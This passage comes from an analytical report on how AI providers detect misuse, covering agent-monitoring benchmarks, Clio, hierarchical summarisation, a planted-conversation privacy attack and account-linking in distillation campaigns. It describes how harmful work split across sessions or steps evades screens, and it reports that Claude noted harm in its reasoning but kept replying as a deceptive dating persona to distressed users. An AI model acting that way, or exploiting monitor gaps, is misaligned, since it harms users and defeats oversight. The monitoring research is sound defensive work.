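The researchers measured how well each set-up separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A screen that judged the agent's latest action in the context of the earlier conversation scored 0.95 on split-up tasks and 0.99 on malicious instructions. One that judged the overall intent of the conversation scored 0.96 on split-up tasks but only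 0.52 on malicious instructions, so a screen that works well against one threat can be nearly useless against another.

Timing was much worse. A first flag earned credit only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the harmful goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email designed to steal passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

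On split-up tasks, the best set-up placed its first flag inside this window in about half of the harmful transcripts. The action-based screen did so in 43% of them, compared with 95% of the malicious-instruction transcripts. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. Some only just missed the window, and a grace period of four messages raised the scores noticeably. But the researchers had picked the best thresholds using the same transcripts they tested on. When they picked them using separate data, the timing scores on split-up tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

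In the benchmark, each screen could flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a large provider. In the invented example, that would mean about 10 million false flags. The action-based screen caught 94% of split-up tasks at this setting, but even if it did equally well on real traffic, only about 1 in 10,000 of its flags would be correct. A screen can have this problem despite a high AUC, because AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that would produce too many false flags for any provider to use.

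Pramod and colleagues also built transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, the action-based screens still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. The benchmark counts such flags as errors because the agent did no harm. They might be useful to an investigator, though, because a refused request can reveal what a user wants. Anthropic's chikungunya investigation, for example, began with a request that a classifier had blocked.

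One AI model generated all the transcripts, including simulated results for every tool call. AI models also labelled the message where harm began in the split-up tasks, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The main tests did not include users actively trying to fool the screens.

Real cases provide some evidence of the timing problem, though. Anthropic described an Iranian malware developer whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic also summarises many interactions and screens the summaries, which can reveal misuse that no single message shows.

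### When the purpose is unclear

The base-rate calculation assumes that every conversation is either malicious or harmless, and that a careful reader could tell which. In some scientific work even an expert can't tell, because the same toxin can be a medicine or a weapon. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, but it is also the active ingredient in Botox, which doctors use in tiny amounts to treat migraines.

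Two researchers described in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked on compounds of this kind. The first used Claude to build an atlas of peptides (small protein-like molecules) from the venoms of several animal groups, then built software to generate improved versions. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas included starting points for molecules that cause paralysis as well as ones that relieve pain, and some potential products derived from toxins that are export-controlled because they could incapacitate people.

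Anthropic was also concerned because the work belonged to a state-supported programme, and international assessments had raised concerns about that location's work on this class of toxins, including the use of AI for weapons. Another reason was that the researcher had cited articles about the possible misuse of protein design, which might suggest knowledge of a weapons purpose, although a careful drug developer would probably read the same articles.

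The second researcher, who asked Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in progress reports, was using computers to redesign a varied set of toxins. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a research priority because of its epidemic threat. Most of the projects had stated medical goals. The vagueness is suspicious, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished work.

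Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic designed it to stop beginners from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were skilled researchers studying new compounds. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the classifier was built to detect something else. A classifier for all work on dangerous toxins might have caught both researchers, but it would also have blocked people developing painkillers.

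Blocking a whole subject can work if the provider is willing to block legitimate work too. On its stronger models, Anthropic blocks work on making viruses more capable of causing a pandemic, whatever the user's purpose. The bird-flu researcher mentioned earlier therefore did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave only limited help.

Anthropic doesn't want to block all toxin research because it has so many medical uses. It concluded that a classifier alone can't block the harmful work while allowing the beneficial work, and that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes. In May 2026, Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, which it could do without deciding what their research was for.

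## Finding misuse that shows only across many conversations

The dating-app network mentioned earlier, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. No single exchange revealed the deception. Even the network's instructions never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for video calls could have come from an honest role-play app.

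The company mixed in real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to support its claim that everyone on the apps was human. These workers took the live video calls and followed users on social media. Users bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in persona. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

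A reviewer who could compare the conversations would have had more evidence, because thousands of supposedly different people were moving through the same fixed stages of courtship. Anthropic didn't say how it found the network, but its researchers have published two methods for comparing conversations. Clio groups similar conversations from many users, while hierarchical summarisation usually condenses one user's activity into a report.

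### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes a way to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Other researchers had already built tools that group and summarise large collections of text. Clio applied this approach to the traffic of a major AI assistant, and most later work on the subject refers to it.

Suppose a user asks for help with her CV and mentions her name and employer. In the version of Clio built for research, her conversation goes through six steps:

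1. A small model answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out personal details. The result might be "The user asked for help improving a CV."
2. Another model turns this description into an embedding (numbers that represent its meaning).
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
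5. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group, along with some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
6. A model checks each summary for private information and removes any that fail.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something as narrow as CVs for nurses. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

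K-means starts with k points, which serve as the centres of the groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres:

J = Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and c₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of the group that contains it. Every conversation has to go into a group, even if it resembles no other. A lone request for help with a poisoning could therefore end up among questions about household chemicals, and the group's summary might not mention it.

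The results also depend on the question used in the first step. A question about the topic would probably group the dating personas with other romantic role-play, most of it harmless. A question about how the user writes instructions might separate them, because the company's personas shared a template.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations about 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set, about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful examples, and some of the harmful topics also overlapped. Staff also checked 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations that covered several subjects.

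### What Clio found

The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's ordinary classifiers. They had Claude rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share of the group that the classifiers had flagged. The two had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

The disagreements were more useful than the correlation, because engineers can group the errors to see which kinds of example to add to a classifier's training data. The classifiers wrongly flagged groups of requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details and the classifiers were looking for attempts to track people. They also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they caught only 31% of a group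 of "unconstrained" role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

These comparisons treat Claude's ratings as the correct answer. The ratings matched human ones fairly well in the check of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But Claude and a classifier could still make the same mistakes, and comparing them would not reveal those mistakes.

Clio also found three kinds of coordinated abuse. In one large group, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. A second group of accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues noted that Anthropic generally doesn't ban people for a single explicit conversation, and that it banned these accounts because they were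 coordinated. A third group of accounts resold access to Claude.

Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a simple search for repeated text, but Clio still grouped their conversations because the meaning was similar. Similar meaning is weak evidence of coordination on its own, since thousands of students may ask about the same exam question on the same evening. Anthropic therefore did not ban accounts automatically because of a Clio group, and staff reviewed them before acting.

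For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. They can also run it on some API traffic, although customers with zero data retention are generally excluded. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses any one person's behaviour. Those promises appear to cover only Clio's use for research, so a reader who has seen only them could easily misunderstand what Clio does in an abuse investigation.

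### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic faced a different problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference may become clear only after hundreds of clicks.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding this kind of misuse. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds at once, which it couldn't do with full interactions.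 In the second stage, a model reads the summaries together, usually for one user at a time, and writes a report on the user's overall activity.

The report also rates the harm of the activity, using Anthropic's definitions and examples, and cites the interactions that support its conclusion. Human reviewers use the rating to decide what to read first. If they agree that a report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The model chose the citations, so a reviewer who read only those would see mostly evidence for its conclusion.

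Staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions and found 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues also described the reports on users as highly reliable, but gave no figure. Reviewers read an interaction only after a report had raised a concern, so their experience is better evidence about false alarms than about misuse the reports missed.

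The worst real misuse the system had found by then was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. This suggests that early users did little harm with the new feature, or that the worst of them went unnoticed.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach outside Anthropic in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave AI agents control of an isolated computer and asked them to carry out malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user. Other models watched each step and could flag the task as malicious at any point. These monitors were 77% accurate on average, and hierarchical summarisation improved on the simpler methods by up to 13%. The gain was larger when a newer model did the monitoring.

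One task was to secretly copy a user's photos into another folder so they could be stolen later. A monitor given only the copy command classified it as harmless because it looked like an ordinary backup, while a monitor also given the instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged it. Providers usually have the instruction too, but a careful thief would not describe the plan in it.

The 77% is the share of malicious tasks that the monitor flagged in Tian and colleagues' experiment, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. As the earlier arithmetic on base rates shows, such a figure is a poor guide to a monitor's value on real traffic. The experiment supports the idea that summaries help a model interpret a sequence of actions, but each task lasted at most 15 steps, so it didn't test whether summaries help connect activity over weeks or between accounts.

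### Looking for known and unknown harms

A classifier for bomb-making instructions takes what Anthropic calls a top-down approach, which relies on knowing what to look for. Clio works from the bottom up. An analyst can look through its groups of conversations without a particular harm in mind and notice a group that seems odd.

Hierarchical summarisation falls between the two. The model is given a list of harms and instructed to flag anything else clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which were not on Anthropic's list for computer use.

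| Method | What it compares | Needs a list of harms | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one conversation | Nothing beyond that conversation | Yes | Harm spread over many ordinary-looking conversations |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Usually the interactions of one user | Yes, but can go beyond it | Operations that divide their work between accounts |
| Clio | Conversations from many users | No | Rare misuse, however serious |

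The last column shows why a provider needs all three. If someone planning a murder reveals the plan in a single conversation, a classifier might catch it immediately, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding it. Clio did find coordinated requests for search keywords, which no classifier had been screening for.

Investigators often combine these approaches. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio on them to look for unexpected harms within a subject it already knew to be sensitive. Most of the election-related activity it removed was fairly mundane, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. More recently, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them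 ordinary civilian science and some with potential for harm.

None of these methods could have proved the dating-app fraud from conversations alone. Grouping could have revealed thousands of personas that shared a script, and a summary of one account might have described them as a large companion service. An investigator would still have had to look at how the company advertised the service to establish that it was deceptive.

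### What followed Clio

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the tool for their own studies. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but the researchers received only summaries and counts. Some groups of conversations involved people breaking Anthropic's rules. Anthropic routinely passes such findings to its Safeguards team, so a study of ordinary use can also produce leads for investigators.

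The trial also showed that Claude can produce false leads, because it answers any question a researcher sets, even when the conversation gives it no basis for an answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a question about people's attitude to running. Claude might decide that somebody who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. Similarly, if the question is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

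Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. It also warned that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. That bias may be tolerable when an investigator then reads the conversations, but it is riskier when nobody can, because a group with an alarming title might contain almost nothing of concern. Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer "nothing notable", or to run a separate classifier first and group only what it flags.

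Other companies have built related systems. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, a study of the privacy of such tools, describe three of them:

- OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use removes personal details and then sorts conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 fixed labels. It publishes only results that combine at least 100 users.
- Microsoft's system for studying health conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant, is closer to Clio. It removes personal details, summarises the conversations, groups them and has a model name the groups.
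- Google's ATLAS, which studies how people use Gemini in the economy, removes personal details and summarises conversations in two steps before assigning them to categories.

All three were built to study ordinary use. Fixed labels make OpenAI's results easier to compare over time, but they make its system less suited to discovering kinds of behaviour that nobody has named. For misuse, OpenAI relies on the separate tools described earlier, including its investigators' pattern-finding software and Private Safety Processing.

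### Do the summaries protect privacy?

Clio's designers claimed that its layers of protection reduced private information to undetectable levels. They tested this on 5,000 conversations, without anyone trying to make Clio leak private information. A model found such information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the final summaries. The same model had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of examples, some with fictional private details added.

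Annamalai and colleagues tried an attack on Clio in which the attacker reads the published summaries to learn what illness a particular person discussed with Claude. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker adds conversations to the data, written so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation and reveal the illness in the summary.

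The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and ran the copy on four families of models. The attacker could decline to answer when the summaries gave no clear result.

| Models running the copy | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
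|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from Qwen. Clio runs on Claude, and Anthropic wrote its instructions for Claude, so 17% is the more relevant result, though still a serious leak. Without the summaries, a model guessing from the same personal details named the right disease for only 22% of all targets, with no indication of which guesses were correct.

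The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2026 studies each used about 250,000 conversations, so the rate would probably be lower still. But the few people affected would have no protection, because the attacker's answers were always correct.

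Across the four model families, Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it rejected none of them. It gave more than half the highest possible privacy rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that details such as age and gender are common. Each detail is common on its own, but the check didn't account for what somebody could learn by combining the details with facts they already knew.

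Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. The target's conversation was always in the data, whereas a real study takes a random sample, and an attacker can't control whether that sample includes a stranger's conversation. The copy also appears to have checked only how many conversations a group contained, while the real Clio requires a minimum number of accounts as well.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It doesn't publish the dates a study covers until afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to add conversations. Its staff also read every summary before release. Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from the 2026 trial. In two weeks they identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially,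 which would also make an attack with planted conversations harder.

The Imperial team worked from finished summaries, so its result doesn't address the objection about planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users routinely send conversations in bulk. In the largest copying campaign that Anthropic has measured, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. On this evidence, the risk to any particular person seems small because the attack is impractical, but the model-based protections would not reliably stop it.

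A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the published result by more than a set amount. Annamalai and colleagues tested Urania, which resembles Clio but adds this noise. When Urania ran on Claude models, even with a weak privacy setting, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. However, the noise makes the summaries less useful, and they cover fewer of the topics in the data.

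*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) studied a simpler failure, in which a summary repeats somebody's words. Mehta planted traceable details, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 synthetic conversations, then grouped the conversations and produced summaries that quoted examples. The planted details appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and removing anything that looked like an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published groups by 41%, from 54 to 32.

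This is a reason to avoid summaries that quote users. Clio is instructed to write short descriptions without personal details instead, so it should be less prone to this failure, though Mehta did not test it. The perfect result is less impressive because the filter included patterns designed to match the planted details. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a summary that disclosed an illness in different words would not have been counted.

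Both studies deal with summaries meant for publication. Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the privacy check in safety work, so confidentiality there depends on limiting which employees can see the results. The CLIOPATRA attack still matters for safety work because, if text in a conversation can change what a summary reveals, it might also make misuse look harmless. Sumers and colleagues kept their summariser's exact instructions secret to reduce the risk of such attacks, whereas Anthropic had already published Clio's.

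## Linking accounts to one operation

To show that a group of accounts is one operation, an investigator needs not only similar requests but also other matches that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Without those matches, a large campaign can look like thousands of small customers. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one suspicious pattern, an average of four prompts per user (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

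### What links one account to another

A shared payment card is often the best clue that accounts belong to one operation, because strangers rarely pay with the same one. Families, employers and resellers are the main exceptions. A shared network is weaker evidence, since one VPN company may serve thousands of people.

Sign-up patterns can also link accounts. If forty accounts open within an hour and their email addresses all follow one format, a script probably created them. This is stronger evidence that the accounts share a creator than that they share a user, because some people create accounts in bulk to sell.

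Closely coordinated traffic is better evidence that accounts belong to one operation than matching working hours, which are weak evidence by themselves because people in the same time zone tend to keep similar hours. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes accounts with synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which software spreads one stream of work over many accounts.

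A *prompt template* is a block of instructions that a program sends with every request, changing only the details. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to write the same 300 words with the same spelling mistake, so accounts that share a template are probably linked. The February disclosure includes an example template that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic received variations of prompts like it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

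A ban can also reveal that accounts are linked. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts used by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. If new accounts continue a job from where the banned ones stopped, the same people are probably behind both. But a proxy service that loses its accounts will move all its customers at once, so the shift may only show that the two pools have the same supplier.

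### Weighing the clues

Investigators can combine clues using *likelihood ratios*. Each ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if two accounts belong to the same operation, divided by its probability if they don't. Suppose half of the account pairs within an operation share a payment card, compared with 1 in 2,000 unrelated pairs. The ratio for a shared card is then 0.5 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,000.

If the clues are independent, the investigator multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

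O = O₀ × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄

Here O₀ is the odds before considering any clues, each L is a likelihood ratio, and O is the final odds. In this invented example, the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that two accounts belong to the same operation.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 10,000 |
| Same card | 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Same network | 5 | 1 to 2 |
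| Same working hours | 3 | 3 to 2 |
| Same prompt template | 200 | 300 to 1 |

Odds of 300 to 1 mean a probability of about 99.7%. Suppose the investigator then learns that the template is a reseller's standard software, which hundreds of unrelated customers use. The template now multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 200, so the final odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. A wrong assumption about how common a template is could therefore make a fairly weak case look conclusive.

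Even the 3 to 1 may be too high, because the calculation treats the clues as independent and so may count a shared location twice. The ratio for working hours assumed that they match in 60% of pairs from one operation and 20% of unrelated pairs. But these two accounts share a network, and unrelated people on one network often live in the same region, which makes their hours more likely to match. If hours match in 50% of such unrelated pairs, the ratio drops from 3 to 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the final odds are only 1.2 to 1.

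The reseller could cause a much larger error. If it pays for all its accounts with one card and sends all their traffic through one network, two accounts will match on card, network and template simply because both came from this reseller. Those matches then no longer help to show that the same customer uses both accounts. If the reseller has 20 equally active customers and gives each their own accounts, the odds that two accounts serve the same customer start at 1 to 19. Matching hours multiply those odds by at most 3, which raises the probability to about 14%.

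Errors also build up when investigators link accounts in a chain. Account A may share a card with B, B may share a template with C, and C may share a network with D, although A and D have nothing in common. If each of the three links is 75% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chain has a 42% chance of being right.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest published attempts to link accounts concern illicit distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

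One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic did not specify how many of these accounts were among the 24,000 it counted as part of the campaigns. If many were, some of the 24,000 probably also served people who had nothing to do with the campaigns.

In September, Anthropic described new campaigns by seven companies. It gave totals for five of them, including Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

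| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 during a ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

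The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of each campaign's intensity. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran on more than 3,500 accounts. Each sent roughly 860 requests a day, which a busy coding agent could easily match. A stronger sign that the accounts were connected was a fixed prompt, added to each request, that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba used the outputs to train its Qwen models.

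A campaign's measured size depends on which accounts investigators include. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US senators dated 10 June, counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the exchanges in the September total took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alibaba's use may have grown that fast, or Anthropic may later have linked more accounts from the earlier weeks to Alibaba. It is also unclear how the 25,000 accounts relate to the two pools in the September report, which gives the size of only one.

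### What ties a pool to a company

Linking accounts does not identify their owner. In one case, OpenAI grouped accounts that appeared to support the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

Anthropic named the companies behind the distillation campaigns with high confidence. The most persuasive evidence it has described is metadata, which it used in February to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not disclose which metadata it used, so outsiders can't judge whether somebody else could have produced the same match.

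The case against MiniMax relied on metadata, infrastructure and the timing of the activity, which matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, so this switch alone would not identify anyone.

Most of the evidence in the September report seems to come from the requests themselves. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, which presumably meant showing it internal code. Anthropic also reported that Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Investigators could hardly have known their reason without reading something the employees wrote. In the Moonshot and DeepSeek cases, some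 requests came from customers who believed they were using those companies' own models.

The timing of Xiaomi's campaign is weaker evidence. Most of the campaign began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and Anthropic suspects the company offered the trial partly to collect conversations it could replay through Claude. But the dates would fit equally well if Xiaomi had offered the trial for ordinary commercial reasons.

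Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies in its September report, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the accounts that produced them belonged to people outside SenseTime, who may not have known about the sale. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic thinks the service was meant to harvest conversations, partly because it offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models and not MiniMax's own. Anthropic did not publish its evidence that MiniMax owned the shell company.

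Anthropic also withheld the lists of accounts, payment records and network addresses behind the distillation findings. This makes it harder for the accused companies to learn how they were detected, but outsiders cannot estimate the likelihood ratios or check whether the clues were independent. In the dating-app case, Anthropic did publish domains and a network address that others could look up.

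OpenAI was more cautious in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the activity, but it attributed only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot and was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. The company cited security reasons for not sharing more.

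That caution seems sensible, because a method that several groups know is weak evidence that any two accounts belong to the same operation. The users were all extracting the model's hidden reasoning by similar means, but outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and Anthropic had caught both Moonshot and DeepSeek using one such technique against Claude.

### The replies, and reasons for doubt

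Much of the public response has come from the Chinese government and state media. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report, China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar accusations by US agencies as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral practice that US companies also use. Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate but objects to covert, unauthorised distillation. The ministry's defence of distillation does not address whether the companies controlled the fake accounts.

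Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when the state-run newspaper covered the June letter. The newspaper instead interviewed Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) covered the September findings but included no reply from any of the accused companies.

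In July, several researchers doubted US government claims that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, citing a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since published more about Moonshot's use of their models. But proof that a company collected millions of answers would not show how much those answers improved its model.

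*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), objects that Anthropic uses the word "attack" for three different accusations: breaking a contract by training on Claude's answers, creating fraudulent accounts, and secretly forwarding customers' requests. The distinction is useful because each accusation needs different evidence. Stolen cards, for example, could prove fraud without showing that anyone trained a model. The commentary also points out that evidence can damage a company once it reaches Congress, even if no court has tested it. Its author is critical of the accused as well, and calls the founders of China's AI companies politically foolish in the title.

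Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it competes with the companies it accuses. It also used the February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China, claiming that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from US models. The published exchange counts don't establish that dependence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the US agencies nor Anthropic measured how important distillation is to China's AI industry.

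This interest is a reason for caution about the parts of the accusations that require judgement, including which accounts belong in a cluster and which exchanges count as distillation. It does not make the accusations false, and some details would be embarrassing to get wrong, such as the claim about named companies' senior staff.

OpenAI's finding partly supports Anthropic's case against Moonshot, but OpenAI also competes with Moonshot. Both companies share information about these campaigns with other AI developers. If one company's conclusion influenced the other's, treating the two as independent would repeat the mistake of multiplying dependent clues.

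### Merging strangers and missing returning users

Proxy services make it easy to merge unrelated people into one cluster. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed all of the pool's traffic to Alibaba would have overestimated the size of Alibaba's campaign and missed part of the other two. The relay behind the orthopoxvirus grant application shows that even a single account can carry requests from unrelated people.

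When one account, such as a reseller's, sends requests for several people, investigators have to sort the requests instead of the accounts. Different templates, languages and subjects may separate the customers, and a sudden change from virology to Japanese tax law is a good reason to suspect more than one customer. The method is less reliable if the reseller adds its own template to every request, because this makes its customers look alike.

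A merging error matters more when a provider accuses a company of distillation than when it bans a proxy's accounts for unauthorised resale, because only the accusation requires knowing which customer sent which request. A ban can still hurt innocent people, since proxy services often use stolen API keys and banning the whole cluster may cut off a key's rightful owner.

Large-scale enforcement leaves little time for such distinctions. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's policy against distillation, says that OpenAI bans whole networks at once, which can total thousands or tens of thousands of accounts a week. At five minutes each, reviewing 20,000 accounts a week would take about 40 full-time reviewers. OpenAI presumably relies heavily on the evidence linking the accounts in each network, so one mistaken link could affect many customers.

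The opposite error is to treat a returning user as a new one. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform that served life-sciences researchers. Its operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. In Canada, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

The invented example helps explain why providers miss such people. A different card only roughly halves the odds that two accounts belong to the same operation, because half the pairs within an operation use different cards. But the investigator also loses the factor of 1,000 that a matching card would have provided. If only the template matches, the odds are about 1 to 100, far too low for a ban.

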